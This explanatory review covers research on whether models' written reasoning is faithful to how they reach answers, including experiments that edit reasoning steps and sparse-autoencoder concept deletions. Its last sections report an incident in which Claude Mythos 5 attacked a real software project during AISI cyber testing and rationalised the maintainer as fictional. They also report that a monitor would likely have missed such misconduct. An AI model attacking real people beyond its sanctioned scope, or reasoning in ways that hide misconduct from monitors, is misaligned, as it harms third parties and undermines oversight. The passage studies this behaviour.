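Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users may assume these steps are the reasons for the answer. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this assumption by editing the steps. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the steps into an answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false. The marks determine the grade, so if a researcher changes a mark, only one new grade is correct.

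They first checked whether a model's answer followed from its own steps, then whether it also followed from the edited steps. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 models they tested.

| Task | Answer matched the model's own steps | Answer also matched the edited steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against tables | 66% | 56% |
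| Predicting a program's output | 74% | 16% |

Across the 12 models, the average difference between the two columns was about 7 points for tables and 18 to 24 points for the other tasks. The first column measures only correlation, since the steps and answer can agree even if the model got the answer some other way. This is clearest in the program task, where the model can work out the output from the program itself, without its written trace, and where the larger Qwen models had the largest gaps.

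Ignoring an edited step may be sensible, because a trace with a false value contradicts the program and most users would want the right output. Somov and colleagues therefore also told two smaller models to trust the edited steps over everything else, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Training Qwen-3 8B to follow the edits raised its score for grading from 52% to 73% but left its score for checking claims about the same.

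The gap almost disappeared when the model only had to pass its steps to an external tool that calculated the answer. Somov and colleagues conclude that some failures came from difficulty applying the rule, although they think capable models bypassed the trace in the program task. The tool works well for a teacher who wants to correct a rubric and get the right grade. But it forces the answer to depend on the steps, so it can't show that the model would have relied on them by itself.

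### Shared concepts that do not always matter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside the models instead. They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning before the answer, and kept the cases where the answers agreed. A sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active directions, gave them a list of "concepts" for each run. They measured how similar the two lists were. Then they deleted the shared concepts from the direct run and recorded

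Δp = probability of the answer before deletion − probability after deletion

The lists were fairly similar in the five models tested, but similarity was a poor predictor of Δp. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was negative in some early layers. A researcher who relied on similarity would therefore have judged many explanations faithful even though their shared concepts hardly affected the answer.

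Deleting the same number of randomly chosen other concepts had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the deletion. The shared concepts as a group therefore mattered more than others. But Δp measures the whole group, so it doesn't identify which concept was responsible. It also concerns concepts that were active when the model gave its answer, and in case studies Wang and colleagues found that the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts in groups with a high Δp.

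### An attack and its stated justification

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during the test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release.

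In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the project's maintainer as an invented character in the exercise. If that was why it attacked, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so that the model could not affect a real person. The model resumed from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added up to 16 clarifications indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

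The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked about the attack, the model needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

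These results are good evidence that the attack did not depend on what the summary said about the maintainer. They are weaker evidence that the model's stated reason played no part, because the clarifications may not have changed how the model treated the maintainer while it was working. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked about the maintainer after every step, and the further the attack had gone, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. A direct question about harm may also prompt a model to weigh evidence that it ignores in the middle of a long task. The separate answers therefore don't prove that Mythos 5 was attacking someone it took to be real.

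Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the models engaged in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence to favor the conclusion that let them finish their task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of simulation, although many human programmers use them. The researchers think training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they lacked information about the training process and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

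One change to the summary did make a large difference. When the researchers added an explicit order not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. By the removal test, the lack of such an order was a cause of the attack in most of the replays, but few people would call it the model's reason for attacking.

The stated justification can make misconduct harder to detect, whether or not it caused the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in a similar incident, an automated monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.
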